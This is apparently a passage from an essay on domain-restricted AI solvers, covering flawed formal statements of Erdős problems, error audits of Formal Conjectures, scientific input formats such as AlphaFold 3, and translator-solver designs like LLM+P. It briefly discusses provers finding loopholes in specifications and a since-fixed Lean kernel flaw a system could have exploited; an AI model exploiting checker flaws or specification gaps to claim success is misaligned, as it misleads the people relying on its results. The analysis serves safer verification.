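The first two examples are real. GPT-4 wrote the Dafny specification for common elements, and according to Lahiri, expert reviewers had labeled it "strong". The polynomial definition comes from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open collection of mathematical statements in Lean.

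Contradictory assumptions are the most dangerous because they make everything provable. Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem oops (x : Nat) (h₁ : x < 3) (h₂ : x > 5) : 0 = 1 := by
  omega
```

The theorem makes a claim about every number that is both below 3 and above 5. There are no such numbers, so the claim has no counterexamples. The contradiction is obvious here, but in a long specification the two assumptions could be pages apart. Similarly, under the faulty polynomial definition, any theorem about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would be true because there would be no such polynomials.

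### Three problems from Erdős

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand mathematical problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. Many are now in Formal Conjectures, and AI systems have been trying to solve them since 2025. Some of the statements turned out to be much easier than the problems mathematicians had in mind.

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, on Problem 124. The system produced a proof in Lean within hours.

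The problem concerns sets of bases *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for any such set, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers start at *d*⁰ = 1. The original version allows only powers above some chosen size and requires that the bases have no common factor.

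Including the 1s makes the problem easy. For 3, 4 and 7, the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of numbers from a list if the list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of all the numbers before it. If *x* is the next number on the list, the powers of each base *d* already listed add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, the total is at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the list starts at 3 and the argument fails at the first step.

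In Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to check the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. The proof appeared to reveal nothing about the harder question in the original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the later collections. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

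*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, reports a separate mistake in the formal text, which initially included an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof happened not to need it.

**Problem 728.** Erdős asked how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* if *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The formal version asked whether the excess can be larger than any chosen multiple of log *n*. For every positive ε and *C*, it required natural numbers *a*, *b* and *n* that meet four conditions:

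- *n* is at least 1.
- *a* and *b* are each larger than ε times *n*.
- The factorials divide as Erdős specified.
- The excess is larger than *C* log *n*, which the Lean text expresses as `a + b > n + C * Real.log n`.

The formula allows *a* and *b* to be much larger than *n*. For example, *n* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 satisfy it for every *C* and every ε below 2. The number 3!2! = 12 divides 4! = 24, and since log 1 = 0, the last condition only requires 5 to be greater than 1. For larger ε, bigger pairs of consecutive numbers also work.

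*Formal Conjectures* classifies this as an error in the source because Erdős's statement lacked the conditions that make the problem difficult, and it cites a discussion on Bloom's website. The corrected version considers only small ε and adds an upper limit, so *a* + *b* must exceed *n* by more than *C* log *n* but less than a slightly larger multiple of log *n*. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which explains Aristotle's proof, suggests a different condition, that neither *a* nor *b* may exceed (1 − ε)*n*. In its solution, *a* and *b* are very close to *n*/2, far from the easy answers.

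**Problem 918.** This problem concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colors that lets every pair of joined points have different colors. The symbols ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ stand for the first three infinite sizes, and ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers. A draft asked for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every part with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number ℵ₀:

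```lean
∀ (W : Set V) (_ : #W = ℵ_ 1), (G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀
```

No such graph exists. Any coloring of ℵ₁ points with only ℵ₀ colors must give ℵ₁ of them the same color. No two of these points are joined, so they form a part with ℵ₁ points that needs just one color.

Commenters on Bloom's website found a trivial answer for one meaning of "part", and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, found a trivial answer for the meaning used in the draft. The correction changed "=" to "≤". Erdős and András Hajnal had written "at most ℵ₀" in 1968, but Erdős omitted "at most" a year later.

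In all three cases the main fault was already in the English, so a reviewer who compared the Lean text with the English word by word would have approved the Lean text.

### How often statements go wrong

Most recorded errors are simpler. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 mistakes that contributors have fixed in the collection.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misread Lean's grammar, for example by misplacing parentheses | 9 | 3% |
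| Misunderstood how Lean defines something | 103 | 35% |
| Misrepresented the English, for example by omitting a condition | 140 | 48% |
| Missed a convention that the source left unstated | 23 | 8% |
| Copied a mistake that had crept into the literature | 15 | 5% |
| Copied a mathematical error in the original source | 1 | less than 1% |

The first three types account for 87 percent of the fixes. Someone who knew Lean well could find these errors by comparing the formal text with the English. The other 39 fixes required knowing what mathematicians had meant. Errors of this kind probably make up a larger share than the table shows, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a faithful translation of a faulty source looks correct.

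The researchers also audited a fixed sample of 100 statements from the collection, half of them solved research problems and most of the rest simple tests of definitions. They found at least 14 that did not match their sources, even though people had reviewed every contribution. Seven had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. The three weaker statements are the main concern for a benchmark, because a system could get credit for proving too little. A customer would have reason to worry about all 14, because a correct answer to a slightly different question may be useless.

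Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, found a much larger gap for problems stated in English. In December 2025 they gave 700 open Erdős problems to Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of its most promising answers. Of these, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 addressed the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50, or 79 percent of the correct answers, depended on a reading he had not meant.

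This figure probably overstates the danger for carefully written specifications. The most common cause was that Aletheia had not been given the definitions Bloom's website uses for terms with several accepted meanings. But some faults came from the original source. Bloom's site had accurately copied Problem 75 from a paper by Erdős that left out a requirement about the size of the graph. Feng and colleagues discovered the omission only after consulting outside experts.

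People can also disagree about whether resolving a formal statement solves the original problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which copies of a language model draft proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. The system resolved nine of 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. In Problem 741, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and the statement remains open for a third.

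### When proofs meet real machines

The best-known examples of correct proofs about inaccurate models come from verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly about how verified code exchanged data with unverified code.

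Proof checkers rely on assumptions too. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their results still depend on Lean's kernel, on Comparator, and on the sandbox that isolates the submission. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a flaw in the kernel, since fixed, that a system could have exploited. Lean also has a shortcut that relies on its compiler instead of its kernel. Comparator rejects proofs that use this shortcut because there are known ways to subvert it.

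For a fan solver, the corresponding assumption is that its simulator is accurate, which no proof about the specification can establish.

### Why the solver would not notice

A mathematician who found that *n* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 answered Problem 728 would suspect a mistake, because Erdős is unlikely to have asked about something so easy. Grice described similar reasoning about speakers. A solver that knows nothing about mathematicians has no basis for this inference. The easy answer meets every condition, and nothing in the formula marks it as worse than a deep one.

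A program could detect some warning signs without knowing anything about people. In Problem 728, increasing *C* is supposed to make the task harder, but *C* has no effect when *n* is 1. A program could report that, as well as any assumption a proof never uses, like the extra hypothesis in Problem 124. But many good proofs don't use every assumption, so a person would still have to decide whether the report mattered.

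A system that knows about people can still fail to notice that a formal statement isn't what they meant. Aletheia was built on a large language model trained on human writing, and it still produced 50 correct answers to unintended questions. Knowledge of people makes it possible to recognize that an answer misses the intended question, but the system also has to look for the problem and have some reason to report it.

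In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that mistakes might do less harm in a system that does not model people. For example, if a programming error reversed the sign of an objective, they would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences. On this view, a domain-restricted AI may misunderstand its task more often, but the worst results should be less severe.

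### Stronger search finds more loopholes

A better solver will find more of the unintended answers that a specification allows. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when automated provers attempt statements across its collection, manual inspection of the results mainly reveals faulty statements. This is expected when the real problems are extremely hard and the mistakes are easy to exploit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 open problems have a loophole in their formal statements. A modest solver finds half of the loopholes and solves 1 percent of the 900 sound problems. It has 50 empty successes and 9 real ones, so about 85 percent are empty. A much stronger solver finds 90 loopholes and solves 20 percent of the sound problems, or 180. Only a third of its successes are empty, but it has found almost twice as many loopholes.

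Errors in the specification matter more in design tasks, because the solver compares many candidates and returns the one with the best score. Suppose a hospital specifies the quietest fan but omits the minimum airflow. A fan that barely turns will then score better than every useful design. If one in 1,000 candidates scores well because of the omission, a solver that tries 100 random candidates has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, while a solver that tries 10,000 is almost certain to.

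### Finding the gap before the solver does

The simplest precaution is to prove things that should follow from a definition. A test that *x* + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to add such tests, and 36 percent of its 7,559 statements test or support definitions. These tests offer little protection against a missing condition, as in Problem 728, where every definition was correct.

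Lahiri describes a method that tests complete specifications against examples with known answers, checking that each specification accepts right answers and rejects altered ones. For example, a specification for finding the items shared by [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should accept [2, 3] and reject [2] and the empty list. GPT-4's specification accepted all three. It was fixed by requiring that an item appear in the answer if, and only if, it appears in both lists. Across the full evaluation, the method found three specifications that experts had mislabeled and two that copying errors had made inconsistent.

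This works only if somebody knows the right answers and thinks of realistic wrong ones. Nobody knows the answer to an open conjecture, so contributors to Formal Conjectures add special cases that mathematicians have already solved. If a prover disproves one of those, a definition is probably wrong.

A prover can also test a formal statement by trying to disprove it. AlphaProof runs on new submissions to Formal Conjectures before they join the collection, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the newer system was also effective at catching flawed formalizations. For engineering specifications, a prover could start by trying to derive 0 = 1 from the assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

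This remedy suits a domain-restricted AI particularly well, because finding loopholes requires no knowledge of people. Engineers could ask the solver for the strangest fans that meet a specification, then add conditions to exclude the useless ones. However, failing to disprove a statement is only weak evidence that it matches what people meant. AlphaProof produced no disproofs in repeated runs on the 100 audited statements, although four of them could not be proved as written. No prover, however powerful, could disprove a statement that is true but weaker than intended.

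Two people who formalize the same request separately may make different mistakes. A solver can then look for an answer that meets one version but not the other, and people can decide which version they meant. The two proposed repairs to Problem 728 could be compared this way, since one limits the sum of *a* and *b* and the other limits each number separately. But this doesn't help if both people copy the same faulty source, as two people formalizing Problem 124 might have done.

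It also helps to write the statement before anyone has a solution, so that no one can adjust it to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, the Lean version used the statement already in Formal Conjectures with only technical changes.

**Expert review.** None of these tests can establish what the author wanted, so somebody who understands the subject still has to read the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom used software to formalize 18 of their 68 conjectures, and Bloom checked each one. Where an Erdős problem had several possible readings, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This reduces the chance of a trivial solution, but also the chance that a solver will find any solution. Of the five AI systems they tested, only GPT-6 Astra resolved any of the conjectures within the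 budget, and it resolved two.

Review is slow, and all 14 faulty statements in the audit had passed it. Feng and colleagues spent the most time checking whether answers addressed the intended problem and whether they were already in the literature. People also tend to approve the specifications they read, as the temporal logic experiments showed.

Software can do some of this work. Palomar, a registry described in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), uses Comparator to check that a proof establishes its formal claim, then uses an AI model to compare the claim with a description in ordinary language. The second check would have to happen outside a domain-restricted solver, since it requires understanding how people write.

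Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians have to infer what he meant from his papers. Engineers can still ask hospital staff what they need from a fan, and the staff are more likely to remember the minimum airflow if the engineers show them a design for a fan that barely turns.

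## Do scientific input formats show that language can be avoided?

Some scientific AI systems already do useful work without taking sentences as input. A biologist gives AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 structure predictor, a list of molecules, and it returns the positions of their atoms. A list is enough because the builders decided in advance what every user would ask.

### One AlphaFold 3 job

This input is a shortened version of an example in Mintlify's *json specification*, a guide to the format:

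```json
{
  "name": "Complex Structure",
  "modelSeeds": [10, 42],
  "sequences": [
    {"protein": {"id": "A", "sequence": "PVLSCGEWQL"}},
    {"ligand": {"id": "F", "ccdCodes": ["ATP"]}},
    {"ligand": {"id": "Z", "smiles": "CC(=O)OC1C[NH+]2CCC1CC2"}}
  ],
  "dialect": "alphafold3",
  "version": 4
}
```

It asks how a very short protein and two small molecules, called ligands, would fit together.

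- `name` labels the job and the folder of results.
- `modelSeeds` contains numbers that start the random part of the calculation. AlphaFold 3 begins with randomly placed atoms and gradually corrects their positions, so another seed can lead to another structure. It produces five structures per seed by default, so this job would give ten.
- `id` gives each molecule a letter.
- `sequence` lists the protein's amino acids in order. P is proline, V is valine, and so on.
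- `ccdCodes` identifies a molecule by its code in the Chemical Component Dictionary, a standard catalog. Cells use ATP to carry energy.
- `smiles` spells out a molecule's structure in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as text. Letters are atoms, `=` is a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and two matching digits join a pair of atoms to close a ring.
- `dialect` and `version` identify the file format.

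Optional fields cover chemical modifications, related sequences, known structures to use as templates, and bonds between particular atoms.

Each result is a file of three-dimensional coordinates with several confidence scores, which *AlphaFold 3 Output* explains. The pLDDT score rates confidence in each atom's position from 0 to 100. Predicted aligned error estimates how far one part of the structure may be misplaced relative to another. Two further scores run from 0 to 1: pTM for the overall structure and ipTM for how the molecules fit together. An ipTM above 0.8 indicates a confident prediction, and one below 0.6 suggests a failure. AlphaFold 3 combines these into a ranking:

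score = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

Disorder is the fraction of the structure that has no fixed shape. Clash is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. In a sample file from EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, ipTM and pTM are both 0.91, disorder is 0.18 and clash is 0, so the score is 0.728 + 0.182 + 0.09 = 1.00. A clash would have reduced it to −99.

No person rates the structures at this stage, but the scores are only the system's estimates of its own accuracy. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the scores generally matched how close predictions came to experimentally measured structures. It also describes a failure with cereblon, a protein that is open on its own and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape whether or not the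 drug was in the input. A biologist can't use the form to ask how cereblon moves from one shape to the other, because the system predicts only still structures.

### Crystals, new proteins and logic puzzles

Other technical systems accept different kinds of input. Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design model released in 2025, takes its constraints from a structured text file, according to RosettaCommons, the group of laboratories that distributes it. Logic and optimization solvers, which are much older, read standard problem files.

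| System | What users can ask for | What they can't ask for | What judges the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | A crystal with chosen elements, symmetry or physical properties | Organic crystals, or a property it hasn't learned | Physics calculations, then experts and a laboratory |
| RFdiffusion3 | A protein that meets constraints on its structure | A protein that is safe for patients | A structure predictor, then a laboratory |
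| Logic and optimization solvers | Values that satisfy exact rules, sometimes at the lowest cost | Anything nobody can write as such a rule | A checker |

A MatterGen request can be as short as `{'dft_mag_density': 0.15}`, an example from PyPI's *MatterGen* that sets a target for magnetic density. Someone making hospital fans might use it to look for a new motor magnet. But Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023) point out in *MatterGen* that a permanent magnet also needs a suitable magnetic order and critical temperature, the temperature above which it stops being magnetic. MatterGen's ready-made versions have no field for either. They also can't design crystals with more than 20 atoms in the repeating unit.

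A material that meets the target number still has to be evaluated in other ways. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (2025), the journal version of the MatterGen paper, describes a search for materials with chosen values of bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression. The researchers generated 8,192 candidates for each of four targets, or 32,768 in total. Software and physics calculations helped reduce these to 75. Experts then chose four using criteria that weren't in the purely numerical request, and the laboratory succeeded in making one.

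In this family of models, the constraints for protein design typically include the protein's length, parts of an existing structure to keep, and places on a target molecule where the new protein should attach. Mintlify suggests using AlphaFold 3 to test the designs by predicting how they would fold. A design can pass this test and still be useless as a medicine, for example because it provokes an immune reaction.

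Logic solvers commonly read a format called DIMACS. This file describes a choice between two wards:

```
c Ward A or ward B gets the new fan, but not both
p cnf 2 2
1 2 0
-1 -2 0
```

The line beginning with `c` is a comment, which the solver ignores. The next line declares two variables and two rules. Variable 1 means that ward A gets the fan, and variable 2 means that ward B does. The first rule requires at least one of these to be true, and the second requires at least one to be false. Each rule ends with 0. As with other constraint problems, a checker can test either an answer or a proof that none exists. The format cannot express that ward A needs the fan more. Optimization formats such as MPS can include that as a numerical weight, but somebody has to choose the number first.

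### Filling in a form

Every AlphaFold 3 job predicts the shape that a set of molecules takes together. The user's reason for wanting the prediction isn't part of the input. Suppose a hospital wants a drug for an antibiotic-resistant infection. There is no field for the infection, so a researcher has to choose a protein that the bacteria need, think of molecules that might block it, and enter them. AlphaFold 3 can predict how each molecule would sit against the protein. The researcher then decides whether any of them is worth making.

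These formats show that a solver can work without language, but not that people can state their goals without it. The builders designed a form for one common scientific need, and the user translates each new goal into entries on it. AlphaFold Server, the free web version of AlphaFold 3, restricts the entries further. According to EMBL-EBI's *Introducing AlphaFold 3*, its users have to pick ligands, ions and chemical modifications from a list, although the underlying model accepts many more.

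Logic solvers are more flexible because their fixed question is more general. Any problem written as true-or-false variables and rules fits the same file format, whether it concerns fans or computer chips, and the solver needs no new training. The rules of logic determine what each line means. By contrast, a magnetic density of 0.15 affects MatterGen's designs only because training has connected such numbers with crystals. As a result, a science model is easier to use for the questions it already covers but harder to extend to new ones.

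### When somebody has a new question

Chemists often know which pocket of a protein they want a drug to fit into, and many older programs let them specify it. AlphaFold 3's ordinary input has no field for this. To test such an input, Abramson and colleagues added a label that marks a ligand and every amino acid within 0.6 nanometers of it, but they had to train a version of the model further to use it. Writing "put the drug in this pocket" in the job's description would not have directed the model to the pocket.

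MatterGen's builders expected people to want new fields, so they designed adapters, small additions to the network that adjust its output according to a requested property. The fan maker could add critical temperature this way, but would need a set of crystals whose critical temperatures were already known. Microsoft Research's *MatterGen* recommends at least several thousand examples, with good coverage of the values users will want. In their own tests, Zeni and colleagues used 605,000 examples for magnetic density, 42,000 for band gap (an electronic property), and 5,000 for bulk modulus.

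*Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), a review, describes avoiding this extra training by steering an already trained model while it generates a crystal. New questions could then take much less work, although somebody still has to supply a program that can estimate the property. The more recent *Property-Guided Diffusion for Inverse Design of Crystalline Materials* (2026) still trains a crystal generator on labeled data for each property, using adapters that users can combine.

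For a domain-restricted AI, the important difference is where the labels come from. Physics calculations can provide thousands of values for bulk modulus that contain no information about people's tastes. If the fan maker wanted a field for "looks less like machinery", the labels would have to come from people or from a model of their opinions. The finished field would then be a small model of humans, even though the user would see only a box for a number.

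### Names, seeds and diseases

Even a form with no sentences in the required fields can contain traces of the person who filled it in. These traces are easiest to find in text that the calculation doesn't need. AlphaFold 3's format has a job name and, from version 4, an optional description of each molecule. The web form in e-INFRA CZ's *AlphaFold 3* also asks for an e-mail address, which is for the computing service, not the model. But it instructs users to leave out the header of a sequence file, where biologists usually identify the protein.

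Software can remove much of this text. In an example from NIH's *Alphafold3 on Biowulf*, a converter takes a file with three proteins and two strands of DNA and replaces labels such as "i1l_intermediate_promoter" with the letters A to E. It keeps the job name "promo", short for "promoter", a stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. Replacing that name with a random number would not change the predicted structure.

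Seeds can contain traces too. Mintlify's example uses 10 and 42, and programmers often choose 42 because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A program could pick the seeds at random instead.

The choice of molecules is much harder to hide. One protein in the NIH file had the label P20226, the database entry for the human TATA-binding protein. The converter removes the label, but anyone with a protein database can look up the sequence and find the name again. The SMILES line in Mintlify's example describes aceclidine, a drug used in eye drops. A general language model could infer that the user might be interested in treating eyes, although nothing in the file connects the molecule with eyes. Nobody can delete this information, because the molecule is what the user is asking about. Over many jobs, the choices could reveal what a laboratory is working on.

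Numbers can also encode facts about people. Zeni and colleagues asked MatterGen for strong magnets with a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 1,250. Economists use this index, the sum of suppliers' squared percentage shares, to measure how much a few suppliers dominate a market. Eight equal suppliers would give 8 × 12.5² = 1,250. The researchers treated anything under 1,500 as low risk, a threshold they attributed to US antitrust authorities. Cobalt and gadolinium were common in the designs when the researchers asked only for strong magnets, but almost disappeared when they added this target. The one extra number reflected which countries and companies supply metals and how much concentration regulators consider safe.

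Solver files have the same problem in a simpler form. Conventional solvers ignore comments, so the fan example works just as well without its comment. If a language model replaced the solver, its input would include the comment, which shows that the problem came from a hospital. Optimization files also usually name each variable, so "WARD_A" might have to become "X1".

### Putting language back in front

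Developers are also connecting these tools to language models so that scientists can describe what they want in ordinary sentences. This doesn't require changing the tools' input formats. Google Cloud's *AlphaFold 3* explains how to run the system on Google's platform for AI agents, where each request still contains the standard AlphaFold 3 input. An agent can discuss a disease with a biologist and then fill in the same fields the biologist would have used.

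Early agents showed that this could let users state a goal without first choosing a program or learning its file format. ChemCrow, from 2023, connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, and it planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent. The Virtual Lab, described in *Nature* in 2025, used a team of language-model agents to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose and combined several protein tools, including an earlier version of AlphaFold, while a human researcher gave high-level guidance.

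Neither project measured how much better the same scientists did with an agent than when using the tools themselves. ChemCrow's developers compared it with GPT-4 working without tools, and chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers. That is evidence that scientific tools improve a language model, but it doesn't show whether a language model helps people who already use the tools. The experiment in which master's students wrote Dafny specifications is better evidence that AI assistance helps users, though it concerned software rather than science.

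Simpler software already provides some of the convenience. NIH's converter can guess whether a sequence is protein or DNA, and a second command checks that the finished file follows the format. Neither task requires understanding why the user wants the structure. An agent adds the most when the user doesn't know what to enter, such as which bacterial protein to target in a resistant infection, but its mistakes are also hardest to notice then. If it picks a protein that the bacteria can live without, the file will still pass the format check, and AlphaFold 3 may return an accurate structure with high confidence scores, even though the protein is no use to the hospital as a drug target.

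## Can a separate translator keep the solver ignorant of people?

When an agent fills in an AlphaFold 3 form for a biologist, AlphaFold 3 receives only a description of the molecules, not the conversation about the disease. Builders of a domain-restricted AI could divide the work in the same way. A translator that has knowledge of people would write a formal specification, a solver that has none would work on it, and a checker would test the answer. A translator could then explain the answer to the user.

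A separate translator keeps knowledge of people out of the solver, but the system as a whole still contains it. The safety case therefore depends on whether users can catch the translator's mistakes and on how capable the translator has to be.

### One request, step by step

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, built an early system with this division. In one demonstration, a home robot had two jobs: to put a mustard bottle, left on the coffee table, back in the pantry, and to get rid of an empty soup can on the side table. GPT-4 turned the request into a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format for planning problems. The main part of the file, slightly shortened, was:

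```
(:init (= (distance coffee-table side-table) 10)
       (= (distance coffee-table pantry) 20)
       (robot-at coffee-table) (hand-empty)
       (at mustard-bottle coffee-table)
       (at soup-can side-table))
(:goal (and (at mustard-bottle pantry)
            (at soup-can recycle-bin)))
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

The `init` lines describe the starting situation, `goal` specifies what must be true at the end, and `metric` gives the quantity the plan should minimize. A second file, which a human expert writes in advance, lists the actions the robot can take, what each one requires and what it changes.

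A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. Liu and colleagues used one called Fast Downward. The best plan was to carry the bottle to the side table, put it down, throw away the can, pick the bottle up again and take it to the pantry, at a total cost of 22. GPT-4's plan, made without the planner, was to take the bottle to the pantry and then go back for the can, at a cost of 31.

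| Part | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Translator (GPT-4) | The request in English and one worked example of a request with its file | The problem file |
| Solver (Fast Downward) | The problem file and the expert's list of actions | A plan |
| Checker | Both files and the plan | Accept or reject |
| Translator again | The plan | An explanation in English |

LLM+P has no separate checker, because the planner's method guarantees that a plan satisfies the specification in the files. A solver that had learned its methods from data would need a checker, which could be a short program that carries out the actions one at a time and tests whether the goal is met at the end.

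The planner never receives the conversation. The file still contains words such as "pantry" and "soup-can", but the translator could replace them with codes, like the variable names in an optimization file.

### Did the division improve the results?

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 20 tasks in each of seven areas. The table shows how often GPT-4 found a plan that worked, with and without the planner.

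| Type of task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Rearranging blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building structures from blocks | 0% | 20% |
| Replacing tires | 15% | 90% |

Across all 140 tasks, the success rate rose from 17 to 69 percent. GPT-4 alone often lost track of the situation. In one example with five blocks, its plan put a block on one that it had already covered two steps earlier.

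GPT-4 also needed a worked example to copy for the translation. Without one, it wrote no usable files in any of the seven areas. In the blocks task, it invented the term "empty" and didn't state that the bottom block was on the table. With an example, most of the remaining failures still came from faulty files. Some floor-tile files didn't record which tiles were connected, so no plan existed. Mistakes like this are easy to notice because the planner finds no plan. A file with the wrong goal would be worse, since the planner would return a correct plan for something the user didn't want.

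*Large Language Models for Planning*, a 2025 survey, describes later systems in which validation software and human experts correct the translation. It also cites evidence that language models are much better at translating planning problems than at solving them.

Fast Downward is ignorant of people because programmers wrote its search methods and it learned nothing from text. But Liu and colleagues chose a planner because it finds correct plans, not because they wanted to isolate it. The planner also works only where an expert has described every possible action.

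### Who translated for AlphaProof?

AlphaProof, the theorem prover that later tested statements for Formal Conjectures, had both human and machine translators. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that people translated that year's six contest problems by hand. For training, a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

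Translation errors probably mattered less in training, because the solver could still practice on a mistranslated problem. In the contest, an error would have made the answer worthless. People could carefully translate the six contest problems, but translating a million training problems would have taken them far too much labor.

AlphaProof solved three of the contest problems. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others.

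It is unclear how much AlphaProof knew about people. Google DeepMind built it from a pre-trained language model and didn't say in the announcement what text that model had learned from. AlphaGeometry 2 looks closer to a domain-restricted solver. Its language model was based on Gemini, but Google DeepMind trained it from scratch on synthetic data, which suggests that the model had Gemini's design but not its knowledge of human writing. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its contest problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, and it could solve 83 percent of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. These results are encouraging, but geometry is unusual because a computer can generate as many practice problems as a developer wants.

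### Later provers rely more on English

Aristotle, the prover behind several of the Erdős results, accepts a formal statement, but its solver still uses natural language. According to *Aristotle* (2025), a language model first writes an informal proof, which the system breaks into smaller claims and translates into Lean. When Lean reports errors, the system requests corrections. The informal proofs often have gaps and some claims are mistranslated, but enough of the claims are useful to improve the results.

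*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, which Aristotle used to produce a formal proof. This almost reversed the usual roles, because the general-purpose model did much of the mathematical thinking and the specialized prover made it checkable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the same division of labor for several other Erdős problems.

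Aristotle can also work with very little English. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026) used it to fill gaps in unfinished Lean files, mostly without informal guidance, and Aristotle proved the central theorems of one part of the project by itself. Giving the system so little English limits what it sees during a task, but not what it learned beforehand.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that receives a whole research paper and a separate file of the statements it must prove. The system proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. The separate file is a useful precaution because it prevents the system from changing its task by misreading the paper. But the system still learns its method of proof from text that mathematicians wrote for each other.

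*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of these provers solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates, and a third solved 11. However, general-purpose models can now solve contest problems without a translator. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Former medalists, not contest officials, graded the proofs, but officials certified the same score for Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think.

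This weakens the original reason for separating the translator from the solver. In 2023, GPT-4 needed a planner because it planned badly. Today, a developer may get more accurate results by giving the solver all the language it can use, so keeping the solver ignorant of people will probably make its results worse.

### Formal queries that people can read

A translator's mistakes matter less if the user can see them. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed a formal language that resembles English. It covers Ansible, a system for managing computers remotely. One query reads:

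```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" settles whether a request to copy a file from one location to another refers to two places on the remote computer or to a transfer between it and the computer that controls it. Ordinary requests leave this open. When Councilman and colleagues gave six language models such a request, all of them assumed a transfer to the remote computer, which wasn't what the researchers meant.

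The language also hides details that users can't be expected to know. For example, a query can contain "install numpy", and a database the researchers compiled by hand supplies the correct package name for each operating system.

In a test of the checker Astrogator, six language models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 of the programs worked. Astrogator accepted 83 percent of the working programs and rejected 92 percent of the faulty ones. As a result, about 80 percent of the programs it accepted worked, compared with 27 percent of all the programs.

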